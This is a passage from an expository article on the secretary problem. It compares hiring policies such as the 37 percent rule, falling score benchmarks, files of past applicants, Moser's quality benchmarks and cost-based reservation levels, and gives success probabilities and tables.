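| 3 | 91 | no | rejects | 123 | rejects |
| 4 | 113 | yes | rejects | 122 | rejects |
| 5 | 102 | no | rejects | 121 | rejects |
| 6 | 88 | no | rejects | 121 | rejects |
| 7 | 116 | yes | **hires** | 120 | rejects |
| 8 | 105 | no | – | 119 | rejects |
| 9 | 99 | no | – | 117 | rejects |
| 10 | 121 | yes | – | 116 | **hires** |

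Neither employer met the other five applicants, who would have scored 110, 94, 112, 103 and 85. The tenth applicant was therefore the best of the 15, and only the employer who used benchmarks hired that person.

The two employers disagree at interview 7. Judged by rank alone, the seventh applicant has a 7 in 15 (47 percent) chance of being the best, which is high enough to hire. The score of 116 lowers that chance to 29 percent, because each of the eight remaining applicants has about a one in seven chance of scoring higher. Waiting for the next better applicant gives a 53 percent chance of hiring the best. At interview 10, a score of 121 has a 66 percent chance of being the highest of all, compared with a 32 percent chance of hiring the best by waiting.

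A small change to the scores would reverse the outcome. If the tenth applicant had scored 111, the seventh would have been the best of the 15, and the 37 percent rule would have selected them. The employer using benchmarks would have rejected the seventh applicant and ended up with the last, who scored 85. Knowing the distribution improves the odds of hiring the best applicant, but the 37 percent rule still does better in some searches.

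By interview 10, the benchmark has also fallen to about 116, the score of the best applicant already rejected. It no longer affects the decision after that, because any applicant who is the best so far will reach it. The employer waits for the next such applicant, as under the 37 percent rule after the look phase.

### How often each policy succeeds

Goldstein and colleagues give the success probabilities for short searches, and Enns gives them for longer ones.

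| Applicants | 37 percent rule | Falling benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 7 | 41.4% | 62.2% |
| 15 | 38.9% | 59.9% |
| 50 | 37.4% | 58.6% |
| 100 | 37.1% | 58.3% |
| Limit for a long search | 36.8% | 58.0% |

Except in the shortest searches, knowing the distribution adds about 21 percentage points.

The success probability falls as the number of applicants rises, but it never drops below the limit. *The Memoryless Best-Choice Problem* (Gnedin and Carreira, 2026) gives a short argument for the fall. Suppose an employer with 15 applicants could recognise the worst one on sight. The employer could ignore that person and treat the search as one with 14 applicants. Knowing who is worst cannot hurt the employer's chances, so the best policy for 14 applicants must do at least as well as the best policy for 15.

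Gilbert and Mosteller found the limit numerically, and Samuels later derived a formula for it:

e^−c + (e^c − c − 1) × ∫ (e^−cx / x) dx = 0.580164

The integral runs from 1 to infinity, and c is the constant 0.804 from before. Tamaki's derivation splits long searches into two kinds. In about 55 percent of them, someone reaches the benchmark while it is still higher than every earlier score. The employer hires that person immediately and gets the best applicant 69 percent of the time. In the other 45 percent, the benchmark falls to the level of the best applicant already rejected. The employer then has to wait for someone better than that applicant, and succeeds 45 percent of the time. Weighting these two success rates by how often each kind of search occurs gives an overall rate of 58 percent.

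Using benchmarks also reduces how often the employer ends up with the last applicant by default, from 37 percent of long searches under the 37 percent rule to 20 percent, according to Demers. The chance of hiring too soon falls less, from 26 to 22 percent, so most of the improvement comes from avoiding hires by default, which are the worse kind of failure.

### How long each search takes

The employer who knows the distribution also finishes sooner. In a long search, they interview 58.0 percent of the applicants on average, according to Demers, while an employer using the 37 percent rule interviews 73.6 percent. The medians are 58.6 and 73.6 percent.

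The average of 58.0 percent matches the success probability because of a relationship Enns found. For each kind of information in the 2004 paper, the average number of interviews under the best policy is n times the success probability, plus the length of any look phase. With 15 applicants, full information gives 15 × 0.599, or about 9.0 interviews. Ranks alone give 5 + 15 × 0.389, or about 10.8.

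Gnedin and Carreira explain why, in long searches, the best policy's success probability equals the average share of applicants interviewed. If the employer lowers all the benchmarks very slightly, the success probability changes at a rate equal to that share minus the success probability. The employer could therefore do better by lowering the benchmarks slightly if the share were larger, or by raising them if it were smaller. Neither change can improve the best policy, so the two quantities must be equal.

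With 15 applicants, the average search lengths differ by less than two interviews, but the lengths are distributed differently. An employer using the 37 percent rule never hires anyone in the first five interviews, while one using benchmarks does so in 28 percent of searches. Either employer may still have to interview all 15 applicants. An employer who wanted a high average score, rather than the best chance of hiring the top applicant, would set lower benchmarks and stop earlier.

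### Simpler ways to use the scores

An employer might prefer a single benchmark to a list of 14. With 15 applicants, the best fixed benchmark in Enns's table is the 90.6th percentile, or about 120 on the example test. The employer hires the first applicant who reaches it, or the last applicant if nobody does.

If K applicants would reach the benchmark, the employer hires whichever of them comes first, and that person is the best of them with probability 1/K. Raising the benchmark reduces K but makes it more likely that nobody qualifies. In a long search, the best benchmark is one that 1.5 applicants reach on average. *Prophets, Secretaries, and Maximizing the Probability of Choosing the Best* (2019) derives its success probability, 51.7 percent, in this way. With 15 applicants, the success probability is 54.7 percent. Even a single fixed benchmark therefore achieves about three quarters of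 the improvement over the 37 percent rule.

Another shortcut is to keep the falling benchmarks but stop checking whether an applicant is the best so far. An employer might do this if different managers held the interviews and nobody kept a record. The risk of hiring someone who has already been beaten is greatest late in the search. If the tenth applicant in the example had again scored only 111, the thirteenth applicant's 112 would pass the benchmark of 107, although the employer had already seen a 116. Hiring the thirteenth applicant would then guarantee missing the best one. The table compares the options for 100 applicants, using figures from Enns and from Carreira's simulations.

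| Policy with 100 applicants | Success probability |
|---|---|
| 37 percent rule | 37.1% |
| One fixed benchmark | 52.2% |
| Gilbert and Mosteller's benchmarks, without checking for best so far | 54.0% |
| The best falling benchmarks for use without that check | 56.5% |
| Gilbert and Mosteller's full policy | 58.3% |

An employer who drops the check should therefore change the benchmarks too. Gnedin and Carreira prove that falling benchmarks are the best policy for an employer who remembers nothing about earlier applicants, though the right benchmarks are much harder to calculate. Carreira estimates that such an employer can succeed about 56 percent of the time in a long search.

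### How exactly the employer must know the distribution

All these figures assume that the employer knows the distribution exactly and that every applicant's score comes from it. *A sharp lower bound for choosing the maximum of an independent sequence* (2015) shows that when each score has a different distribution, an employer who knows all the distributions and has a long list of applicants does no better, in the worst case, than one who sees only relative ranks.

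Knowing many facts about a distribution is not always enough to improve on the 37 percent rule's guarantee. *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2026) considers someone who knows every moment of the distribution, meaning the average score, the average squared score, the average cubed score and so on. Distributions with different shapes can share all these averages, and the guarantee for such an employer is exactly the success probability of the 37 percent rule. A test manual that reports only a mean and a standard deviation gives much less information, so the employer also needs a good reason to believe that the scores follow a bell curve.

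A more common mistake is to use the wrong population. The test's publisher may have set the mean of 100 by testing the general public, while people who apply for a skilled job average 110. The first benchmark, 124, would be only at the 82nd percentile of applicants. An applicant who scored exactly 124 would have a 7 percent chance of being the best of 15, instead of the 45 percent the employer expects.

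If the employer uses the published benchmarks for the whole search, the success probability falls from 59.9 to about 40 percent. If applicants instead average 90, the benchmarks are too high, so the employer too often ends up with the last applicant and the success probability is about 42 percent. An error of ten points in either direction, or two thirds of a standard deviation, removes most of the advantage over the 37 percent rule, which would still succeed 38.9 percent of the time because it does not use the published scores.

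## A file of past applicants

An employer who has no published table for a test, or no reason to trust the one that exists, may still have a file of scores from people who applied for the same job in earlier years. The file is a sample from the distribution of scores, not the distribution itself. Nobody in the file is available now, so the employer still wants the best of the current applicants, even if someone in the file was better.

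Campbell and Samuels calculated in 1981 how much such a file helps. In their model, the employer learns only how each current applicant ranks against everyone seen so far, past and current. In a long search, the best policy's chance of success rises from 37 percent with no file to 58 percent when past applicants vastly outnumber current ones. With equal numbers of past and current applicants, it is about 50 percent, so a file of that size provides nearly two thirds of the benefit of knowing the exact distribution of applicant quality.

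An employer with a file of past applicants doesn't have to assume that scores follow a bell curve or any other distribution. A score of 312 on an unfamiliar test means very little without a file, but an employer who has one might find that 312 would have been the third best score among last year's hundred applicants. The employer uses the scores only for this comparison, so any measure will do if it ranks past and current applicants on the same scale.

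### One timeline for everyone

Correa, Cristi and colleagues solved nearly the same problem by a simpler method in *The Secretary Problem with Independent Sampling* (2024), and learned of the 1981 work afterwards. They place all applicants at random on a timeline from 0 to 1. The past applicants are those who fall before a point p, so p is also their share of the total. With 100 past and 100 current applicants, p is 0.5 and the current search runs from 0.5 to 1. The 20th interview takes place at time 0.6, because the employer has by then seen 120 of the 200 people.

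The best policy uses a fixed list of times, t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on. The employer rejects everyone before t₁. Between tₖ and tₖ₊₁, the employer hires a current applicant who meets two conditions:

1. The applicant is the best so far in this search.
2. The applicant beats the k-th best past applicant.

The first six times are 0.368, 0.642, 0.752, 0.810, 0.846 and 0.871. The benchmark therefore starts at the best past score and drops to the second best, then the third best, and so on as the search continues. These scores replace the percentiles that an employer with full information would use.

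### Where the times come from

Suppose that at time t an applicant is the best so far in this search, but k − 1 past applicants were better. This applicant then ranks k-th among everyone seen. Hiring them succeeds if no later applicant is better, which happens exactly when the top k people on the whole timeline have all appeared by time t. In a long search, the chance of this is t^k.

The employer could instead wait for the next applicant who is better than this one. If j of the remaining applicants are better, the first of them is also the best of them with probability 1/j. Averaging over the possible values of j gives the chance of success from waiting:

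t^k × [log(1/t) + (t^−1 − 1)/1 + (t^−2 − 1)/2 + … + (t^−(k−1) − 1)/(k − 1)]

At tₖ, hiring and waiting are equally good, so the bracket must equal 1:

log(1/tₖ) + (tₖ^−1 − 1)/1 + … + (tₖ^−(k−1) − 1)/(k − 1) = 1

When k is 1, only the logarithm remains, and t₁ is 1/e, the cut-off of the 37 percent rule. When k is 2, the equation is log(1/t) + 1/t − 1 = 1, which gives t₂ ≈ 0.642. Without the logarithm, the left side is the same as in Gilbert and Mosteller's equation for the benchmark percentile when k − 1 applicants are still to come.

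The past share p does not appear in these equations. The employer's chances at time t depend on t and on how many earlier applicants were better than the current one. It makes no difference whether a weaker applicant came last week or last year. An employer can therefore calculate the times once and use them with a file of any size, starting at the point on the timeline where the file ends.

### When the look phase disappears

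An employer with a file of past applicants should still see 37 percent of people before hiring anyone, but the past applicants count towards the 37 percent.

Suppose an employer has 25 past applicants on file and 100 current ones to interview. The look phase should cover 37 percent of all 125 people, or 46. The file supplies 25 of them, which leaves 21 current applicants to interview and reject. Each past applicant reduces the number of these interviews by only about 0.63, because a bigger file also increases the total to which the 37 percent applies.

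Once p reaches 1/e, or about 58 past applicants for every 100 current ones, the file replaces the whole look phase. An employer with a larger file can hire the first current applicant if that person is better than everyone on file.

The table shows the look phase and the success probability for files of different sizes. The probabilities come from Correa and colleagues' formula for a long search.

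| Past applicants per 100 current ones | Current applicants rejected in the look phase | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 36.8% |
| 10 | 30 | 38.7% |
| 25 | 21 | 41.4% |
| 50 | 5 | 45.5% |
| 100 | none | 50.2% |
| 200 | none | 53.3% |
| 400 | none | 55.3% |
| Limit for a very large file | none | 58.0% |

When the file is small enough that a look phase remains, the formula reduces to 0.368 + 0.199p + 0.136p² + 0.104p³, plus ever smaller terms. The first 50 past applicants raise the success probability by almost nine percentage points, while expanding the file from 200 to 400 raises it by only two. Records from one or two earlier searches therefore give an employer most of the benefit of a file.

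### A hundred past and a hundred current applicants

With 100 past and 100 current applicants, the employer starts at time 0.5, between t₁ and t₂, so there is no look phase. The benchmark is at first the best past score. It changes after about the 28th, 50th and 62nd interviews, then increasingly often. The last column gives typical values for the top scores in a file of 100 on the example test (mean 100, standard deviation 15).

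| Interviews | Past applicant to beat | Typical score to beat |
|---|---|---|
| 1–28 | the best | 138 |
| 29–50 | the second best | 132 |
| 51–62 | the third best | 129 |
| 63–69 | the fourth best | 127 |
| 70–74 | the fifth best | 125 |

By about the 85th interview, the applicant has to beat only the tenth best past score, and for the last two interviews there is no benchmark. In every interview, the applicant must also be the best so far in the current search.

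If the first applicant beats everyone on file, they have about a 50 percent chance of being the best of the current hundred. An employer who rejected them would succeed about 35 percent of the time, so hiring them is the better choice. Under the 37 percent rule, the employer would always reject the first applicant.

Now suppose an applicant scores 135, which only one past applicant beat, and is the best interviewed so far. At the 20th interview, this person has a 36 percent chance of being the best of the hundred. Waiting succeeds at least 42 percent of the time, so the employer should wait. At the 40th interview, an applicant with the same score who is the best so far has a 49 percent chance, compared with 38 percent from waiting, so the employer should hire.

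A simpler policy is to hold out for someone better than anyone who has ever applied. With 100 past and 100 current applicants, this fails half the time because the best of the 200 is in the file. Its success probability is p × log(1/p), where p is the share of all applicants who are in the file. That comes to 34.7 percent, which is lower than for an employer who ignores the file and follows the 37 percent rule. A bigger file makes the policy worse, and with 400 past applicants it succeeds only 18 percent of the time.

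Lowering the benchmark raises the employer's chance of success, and most of the gain comes from the first step. Accepting someone who scores below only one past applicant, from the 29th interview on, adds 10.0 percentage points. Accepting someone who scores below only two, after the 50th interview, adds another 3.4 points, and the later steps together add about 2.1. An employer who wants simple instructions could stop lowering the benchmark at the third best past score and still succeed about 48 percent of the time.

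The employer can also follow the policy without knowing how many people will apply. Suppose applications arrive at random moments over ten weeks, as they did last year, and at about the same rate. The file then covers half the timeline, and the benchmark changes 28, 50 and 62 percent of the way through the ten weeks.

Applicants can also come from different populations. Nuti and Vondrák (2022), in *Secretary Problems*, consider an employer who has one past score for each current applicant, drawn from that applicant's own distribution. For example, a firm might see one graduate a year from each of several colleges and have the score of last year's graduate from each. If this year's graduates come in random order, the firm can hire the best one at least 50.09 percent of the time, and no policy can guarantee more than 50.24 percent.

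As in Googol, these figures are guarantees, and an employer who knows the shape of the distribution may do better. Correa and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee more for every possible set of scores, even if it uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

### When the order is not random

Applicants may not come in random order. The keenest may apply on the first day, or an agency may send its strongest candidates last. The 37 percent rule's guarantee then no longer holds. If each of 100 applicants is better than the one before, the rule selects the 38th, who is the 63rd best. It also rejects the best applicant if they come first.

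The falling benchmarks have the same weakness. Someone who wanted them to fail could put the best applicant last and the second best just before. The benchmark would have disappeared by then, so the employer would hire the second best applicant if they hadn't already hired someone else.

A file lets the employer do better with a fixed benchmark. Correa and colleagues set it at the k-th best past score, where k is 1/(1 − p) rounded down, and the employer hires the first applicant who beats it. The value 1/(1 − p) is the total number of past and current applicants divided by the number of current ones. With 250 past and 100 current applicants, it is 3.5, so the benchmark is the third best past score.

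This policy hires the best current applicant with probability at least k p^k (1 − p), whatever the order. To see why, rank all the past and current applicants together and suppose that two things are true:

- Exactly one of the top k people is a current applicant.
- The person ranked k + 1 is a past applicant.

The file then contains k of the top k + 1 people, including the person ranked k + 1, whose score is the benchmark. Only one current applicant beats that score. This applicant is the best of the current group, and the employer hires them no matter when they appear.

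Each person is in the file with probability p, independently of the others. The one current applicant can be in any of the top k places, and each of these k arrangements has probability p^k (1 − p), because it contains k past applicants and one current one. Their total probability is k p^k (1 − p).

Moving the benchmark from the k-th to the (k + 1)-th best past score multiplies this guarantee by p(k + 1)/k. This does not lower the guarantee as long as k + 1 is at most 1/(1 − p), so the best k is 1/(1 − p) rounded down.

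With equal numbers of past and current applicants, k is 2 and the guarantee is 2 × 1/4 × 1/2, or one quarter. Using the best past score as the benchmark gives the same guarantee, because 1/2 × 1/2 is also one quarter. *Online Algorithms for Repeated Optimal Stopping* (2025) applies this benchmark to someone who repeatedly faces the same kind of search. They use the best score from the first search as the benchmark for every later one.

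The next table compares the fixed benchmark with the falling ones.

| Past applicants per 100 current ones | Fixed benchmark | Fixed benchmark, any order | Fixed benchmark, random order | Falling benchmarks, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | best past score | 22.2% | 36.6% | 45.5% |
| 100 | second best | 25.0% | 42.3% | 50.2% |
| 200 | third best | 29.6% | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| 400 | fifth best | 32.8% | 46.9% | 55.3% |
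| Limit for a very large file | – | 36.8% | 48.5% | 58.0% |

An employer who guards against an unfavourable order therefore gives up eight or nine percentage points when the order turns out to be random. Kaplan, Naori and Raz (2019) proved in *Competitive Analysis with a Sample and the Secretary Problem* that a similar trade-off is unavoidable when the file is large enough and the employer wants high average quality. *Sample-Driven Optimal Stopping* (2023) studies the random-order case for the same aim.

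As the file grows, the guarantee for any order approaches 1/e, the success probability of the 37 percent rule. Unlike that rule, the policy that achieves this guarantee has no look phase and does not depend on who is best so far.

### Why nobody can guarantee more than a quarter

Correa and colleagues prove that k p^k (1 − p) is the most any policy can guarantee when the order is unfavourable. They introduce the argument with a small example in which p is one half.

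Suppose the current applicants come in order from weakest to strongest, and the employer doesn't know how many people there are in total. We can write the ranking of everyone, from weakest to strongest, as a string of letters, with P for a past applicant and C for a current one. For example, CPC means that the weakest and the strongest of three people are current applicants. The employer succeeds by hiring the last C, and having everyone in the file counts as a failure.

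Now suppose some policy succeeds more than a quarter of the time for every total number of people:

1. With one person, the only possible success is C. The employer must therefore hire the first applicant if the file is empty, and so fails in the case CC.
2. With two people, PP is also a failure. To succeed more than a quarter of the time, the employer must succeed in both CP and PC, and so must hire the first applicant if the file holds one person.
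3. With three people, this leaves only CPP, PCP and PPC out of eight equally likely cases. The employer needs all three, and so must hire the first applicant if the file holds two people.
4. With four people, the employer now fails whenever there are two or more current applicants. Only the four cases with a single current applicant are left, out of 16.

Four out of 16 is a quarter, so no policy can do better than that for every total. The example uses very small groups and leaves out policies that make random choices. The full proof covers large groups, random policies, other values of p, and employers who know the total in advance.

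### Misjudging the number of applicants

The fixed benchmark depends on p, so the employer needs a fair idea of how many people will apply. Suppose an employer has 700 past applicants on file and 100 people apply. The right benchmark is the eighth best past score, which guarantees a success probability of 34 percent. An employer who had expected about 200 applicants would have used the fourth best score, which guarantees 29 percent. One who had expected only 18 would have used the 39th best score. Several applicants would probably beat it, the employer would hire whichever of them came first, and the guarantee would be just 3 percent.

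It is therefore much safer to expect too many applicants than too few. Correa and colleagues show that no policy guarantees any success if the employer knows neither the number of applicants nor the share of people who ended up in the file.

### If the labour market has changed

All of these results allow for an unfavourable order of interviews, but they assume that chance alone decides who is in the file and who is in the current group. A recession that put many skilled people out of work would break this assumption, as would a new competitor that hired most of the skilled applicants. The file can also mislead an employer in a stable market, for example by making current applicants look weak because past managers recorded only the scores of those they shortlisted.

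If every current applicant is better than everyone on file, the employer with 100 past and 100 current applicants hires the first person interviewed and succeeds 1 percent of the time. Smaller differences between the two groups lower the success rate less. The table shows how often the employer succeeds with the falling benchmarks if high scorers have become more or less common since the file was made, assuming the change is by the same factor at every high score.

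| High scorers among current applicants, compared with the file | Success probability |
|---|---|
| One fifth as common | 40% |
| Half as common | 50% |
| Equally common | 50% |
| Twice as common | 44% |
| Five times as common | 31% |

An employer who ignores the file and uses the 37 percent rule succeeds 37 percent of the time in every row, so the file is worth using even if high scorers have become twice or half as common. If they have become five times as common, the employer does better by ignoring it. Near the top of a bell curve, a fivefold increase corresponds to the average on the example test rising about ten points, so that one applicant in 20 reaches a score that one in 100 used to reach.

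An improvement in the market does more harm than a decline because it leads the employer to hire too soon. If high scorers are five times as common, five current applicants will, on average, beat the best past score, and the employer hires the first of them to appear. If high scorers are less common, the benchmark starts too high but falls anyway, so the employer often has time to recover.

The market may also shift during the search. *Opportunity costs in the game of best choice* (2019) considers a trend that makes each applicant slightly more likely than the one before to be the best of all. However small the trend, the best policy in a long enough search is to reject everyone except the last applicant, but the search must be very long. With 100 applicants, each 1 percent more likely than the one before to be the best, a look phase of 37 people still succeeds 41 percent of the time. The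 best look phase, about 45 people, raises this only to 42 percent.

An employer can test whether a file is out of date by comparing it with the first few current applicants. If nothing has changed, about two of the first 20 should score in the top tenth of the file. Eight would be strong evidence that the market has improved, since chance would produce that many less than once in a thousand searches. But the test takes time, and one of those 20 may be the best applicant. *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time* (Kehne and Kesselheim, 2025) points out that checking whether earlier information is right can mean rejecting people the employer would hire if the information were right.

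*Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (2025) proposes a policy that brings back the look phase to protect the employer if the earlier information is wrong. The employer rejects everyone for a time, then hires the first applicant who is the best so far and also meets a benchmark based on that information. If no one has been hired by a later point, the employer drops the benchmark and hires the next applicant who is the best so far. Because the first and last stages ignore the earlier information, the policy keeps some chance of success even if that information is completely wrong. However, the paper also proves that no policy can succeed 58 percent of the time when the information is right and still guarantee 37 percent when it is wrong.

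## Hiring for quality instead of only the best

Suppose the employer drops condition 6 and instead wants to hire someone with as high a score as possible on average. The second-best applicant is then worth nearly as much as the best, and the main danger is hiring a weak applicant.

### Cayley's lottery

This aim is older than the secretary problem. Ferguson traces it to a puzzle the mathematician Arthur Cayley published in 1875. In it, a lottery has tickets worth known sums of money. A player draws a ticket and either keeps it or discards it and draws again from the rest, up to a fixed number of draws.

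Cayley's example has four tickets, worth £1, £2, £3 and £4. A player with one draw gets £2.50 on average. With two draws, a player who first draws the £3 ticket should keep it, because the other three average £2.33, but a player who first draws the £2 ticket should draw again, because the others average £2.67. This policy yields £3.17 on average. With three draws, the player should discard even the £3 ticket on the first draw, since two more draws from the remaining tickets yield slightly more than £3 on average. The overall average rises to £3.54. A player with four draws can wait for the £4 ticket.

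Cayley found these answers by working backwards from the last draw. Leo Moser, who later helped solve Googol, revived the puzzle in 1956 and replaced the tickets with independent scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. On that scale, a score of 0.8 is the 80th percentile.

### Moser's benchmarks

Let E(m) be the average score that the best policy achieves with m applicants left. With one applicant left, the employer must hire that person, so E(1) = 0.5.

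Now suppose m + 1 applicants are left and the employer interviews the first of them. Rejecting this person leaves m applicants, who are worth E(m) on average. The employer should therefore hire anyone who scores at least E(m). There are two cases:

- With probability E(m), the score is below E(m). The employer continues and gets E(m) on average.
- With probability 1 − E(m), the score is above E(m). The employer hires this person, whose score averages (1 + E(m))/2.

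Multiplying each probability by its average result and adding gives E(m)² + (1 − E(m)²)/2, which simplifies to Moser's recursion:

E(m + 1) = (1 + E(m)²)/2

E(m) is both the average result with m applicants to come and the benchmark for the applicant just before them. It rises from E(1) = 0.5 to E(2) = 0.625, E(3) = 0.695 and so on, up to E(10) = 0.861.

*A Stopping Game on Zero-Sum Sequences* (2024) notes that the same argument works for any distribution. The benchmarks, however, change with the distribution's shape. The table gives them as percentiles for uniform scores and for a bell curve. The last column repeats the benchmarks for an employer who wants only the best applicant.

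| Applicants still to come | Highest average score, uniform | Highest average score, bell curve | Best chance of hiring the top applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 65.5 | 69.0 |
| 3 | 69.5 | 73.6 | 77.6 |
| 4 | 74.2 | 78.5 | 82.5 |
| 5 | 77.5 | 81.9 | 85.6 |
| 6 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| 7 | 82.0 | 86.3 | 89.4 |
| 8 | 83.6 | 87.7 | 90.6 |
| 9 | 85.0 | 88.9 | 91.6 |
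| 10 | 86.1 | 89.9 | 92.4 |

An employer who cares about quality accepts lower scores than one who wants only the best applicant, because ending up with a poor hire is worse than hiring someone who is nearly the best. Under Moser's policy, the employer also ignores applicants already rejected, since they can no longer be hired, so the person chosen need not be the best so far.

In one version of the 15-applicant example, the employer who wanted only the best ended up with the last applicant, who scored 85. Moser's benchmark for the thirteenth applicant on that test is 106, so an employer using it would have hired that person, who scored 112, even though the seventh had scored 116.

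### How the shape of the distribution matters

Only percentiles mattered when success meant hiring the best applicant, but an employer who cares about quality also has to consider the distances between scores. On a bell curve, very high scores are rare but far above the rest, so the employer has more reason to wait for one than on a uniform scale, where nobody can be much better than an applicant at the 95th percentile.

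One way to compare policies in a long search is by the average number of later applicants who will score above the current benchmark. This number is about 0.8 for an employer who wants only the best and 2 under Moser's policy with uniform scores. *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (Katriel, 2025) derives a general formula for the benchmark. When scores have an exponential distribution, so that each extra point is equally hard to gain, the formula gives an average of 1 such applicant.

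For a Pareto distribution, whose upper tail falls off as 1/x^α, the same formula gives 1 − 1/α. If α is 2, this is only 0.5, so an employer who wants a high average score is choosier than one who wants only the best. This could happen in a job where the top performer produces many times as much as the runner-up.

Katriel's model also allows for an uncertain number of applicants, who arrive at random moments before a deadline. The employer knows only the average rate. With uniform scores and ten more applicants expected, the benchmark is 0.857 if the employer takes the next applicant after the deadline, and 0.833 if the post stays empty and an empty post is worth nothing.

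### How well Moser's policy does

*Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026) restates bounds that put the hire's average score very close to 1 − 2/n when the number of applicants, n, is large. With 100 applicants, the hire's average score is 0.981. The best of the 100 averages 0.990, so an employer who could see every score in advance would gain less than 0.01 on average.

The search is also shorter. When there are many applicants, Moser's employer interviews a third of them on average, compared with 58 percent for an employer who uses the benchmarks to find the best applicant and 74 percent for one who follows the 37 percent rule. Half of the searches by Moser's employer end within the first 29 percent of applicants.

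Moser's policy finds the best applicant in about 41 percent of long searches with uniform scores, more often than the 37 percent rule does, even though finding the best is no longer the aim. The benchmarks designed for finding the best do less well on average quality. An employer who uses them ends up with the last applicant in a fifth of long searches, which lowers the average score to about 0.90.

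These figures assume the test can distinguish any two applicants. Gnedin also considers a test with only as many possible marks as applicants, all equally likely, so ties are common. If the marks are numbered from 1 at the top, the person hired has an average mark of about 2.5 when there are many applicants.

### When each interview costs something

Moser's benchmarks fall because the applicants run out. An employer who can always advertise again doesn't run out of applicants, but each interview takes time and money. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of Ferguson's textbook on optimal stopping, solves this version of the problem.

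Let c be the cost of an interview, in the same units as the score, and let V be the average net result of the best policy. After rejecting an applicant, the employer faces the same search as at the start, because the money already spent is gone and the supply of applicants never shrinks. Continuing is therefore always worth V, so the employer should keep V as a fixed benchmark and hire the first applicant who scores at least that much.

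To find V, imagine an applicant who scores exactly V. One more interview would bring an improvement only if the next person scored higher, and the average improvement, counting zero when there is none, must equal the cost:

average of max(X − V, 0) = c

Here X is the next applicant's score. If the average improvement were larger than c, another interview would be worth paying for. If it were smaller, the employer should already have stopped.

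With uniform scores, the next applicant beats the benchmark V with probability 1 − V, and those who beat it do so by (1 − V)/2 on average. The equation becomes (1 − V)²/2 = c, so V = 1 − √(2c), as long as c is no more than 0.5. If each interview costs 0.02, the benchmark is 0.8. One applicant in five reaches it, so the employer holds five interviews on average and spends 0.10. The person hired scores 0.90 on average, which leaves a net result of 0.80, equal to the benchmark.

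The employer's standard should rise only slowly as interviews get cheaper. The average number of interviews is 1/√(2c), where c is the cost per interview, so the cost has to fall to a quarter for the average to double. At a cost of 0.005, the benchmark is 0.9 and the search takes ten interviews on average.

The calculation works for other distributions too. The example test has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If an interview costs as much as 1.5 points are worth to the employer, the benchmark is about 113.5 and the search takes a little over five interviews on average. The hard part in practice is putting a price on a point.

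With both a cost and a limit on the number of applicants, the benchmark still falls as applicants run out, but it starts lower. With uniform scores, a cost of 0.02 and ten applicants still to come, it is 0.778 instead of Moser's 0.861.

The chapter adds that being able to return to rejected candidates would not help this employer. Those candidates all fell below the benchmark, which has not changed.

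### Reservation wages and satisficing

Economists know this policy from the study of unemployment. In 1970 John McCall modelled a worker who receives one wage offer at a time from a known distribution and must accept it or keep looking. The worker's best policy is to accept the first offer at or above a fixed "reservation wage", at which the cost of waiting equals the expected gain from another offer. Unemployment benefit lowers the cost of waiting and so raises the reservation wage, just as cheaper interviews raise the employer's benchmark.

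The policy also resembles what Herbert Simon called satisficing in the 1950s. Simon argued that people rarely have the knowledge or the time to find the best option. Instead, they set a level that would be good enough, take the first option that reaches it, and adjust the level if suitable options prove easy or hard to find. In the search with a fixed interview cost, taking the first applicant who is good enough is the best policy if the level is right. But the employer has to know the distribution of scores to calculate that level, and Simon argued that people usually lack such knowledge.

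The table shows how much a wrong level costs when scores are uniform and each interview costs 0.02.

| Benchmark | Average number of interviews | Average score of the person hired | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.750 | 0.710 |
| 0.70 | 3.3 | 0.850 | 0.783 |
| 0.80 | 5.0 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 0.90 | 10.0 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

A benchmark that is 0.1 too low reduces the net result by less than 0.02, while one that is 0.1 too high reduces it by 0.05, so an employer who has to guess should guess low.

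### A shorter look phase

Many employers want a good hire but cannot measure an applicant's quality before hiring. *A rank-based selection with cardinal payoffs and a cost of choice* (2008) describes a version of the problem that J. Neil Bearden studied in 2006, in which the decision-maker chooses by rank but benefits from the true value of the selection. In this version, the employer learns only whether each applicant is the best so far, and discovers how good the chosen applicant is after hiring them.

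Suppose scores are uniform and the employer rejects the first k of n applicants before hiring the next one who is best so far. The employer hires at interview j, if it is not the last, with probability k/(j(j − 1)). The person hired is the best of j people and so averages j/(j + 1). With probability k/(n − 1) the employer reaches the last applicant without having hired anyone, and that person averages ½. Adding everything up gives the average score:

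1 − ½ × [1/(k + 1) + k/n]

The first term in the bracket is the loss from setting the bar after seeing too few people, and the second is the loss from ending up with the last applicant. Their sum is smallest when k + 1 is about √n, so the look phase should cover roughly the square root of the number of applicants. With 100 applicants, that means rejecting the first nine people instead of the first 37.

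The shorter look phase raises the average score from 0.802 to 0.905 but lowers the chance of hiring the best applicant from 37.1 to 22.1 percent. With a million applicants, the look phase would be 999 people, or 0.1 percent, far below 37 percent. Zhao (2019) finds in *An Asymptotic Analysis on Generalized Secretary Problem* that a cut-off of this order is best for most ways of valuing applicants.

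However, this policy only hires someone who is the best so far. That restriction makes sense when the employer wants only the best applicant, but late in a search the second best so far may be an excellent hire. An employer who knows every applicant's relative rank can do much better.

### The lowest average rank

If the employer sees only relative ranks and scores are uniformly distributed, maximizing the average score is the same as minimizing the average rank, where the best applicant has rank 1. This is because the r-th best of n applicants scores 1 − r/(n + 1) on average, so each place down the ranking lowers the average score by the same amount.

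Lindley posed the rank problem in 1961, and Y. S. Chow and three colleagues solved it for long searches in 1964. Bruss and Ferguson (1992) report in *Minimizing the Expected Rank with Full Information* that under the best policy, the person hired has an average rank of 3.8695. This number barely depends on how many people apply, so even with a million applicants, an employer who can only compare them with one another hires roughly the fourth best on average.

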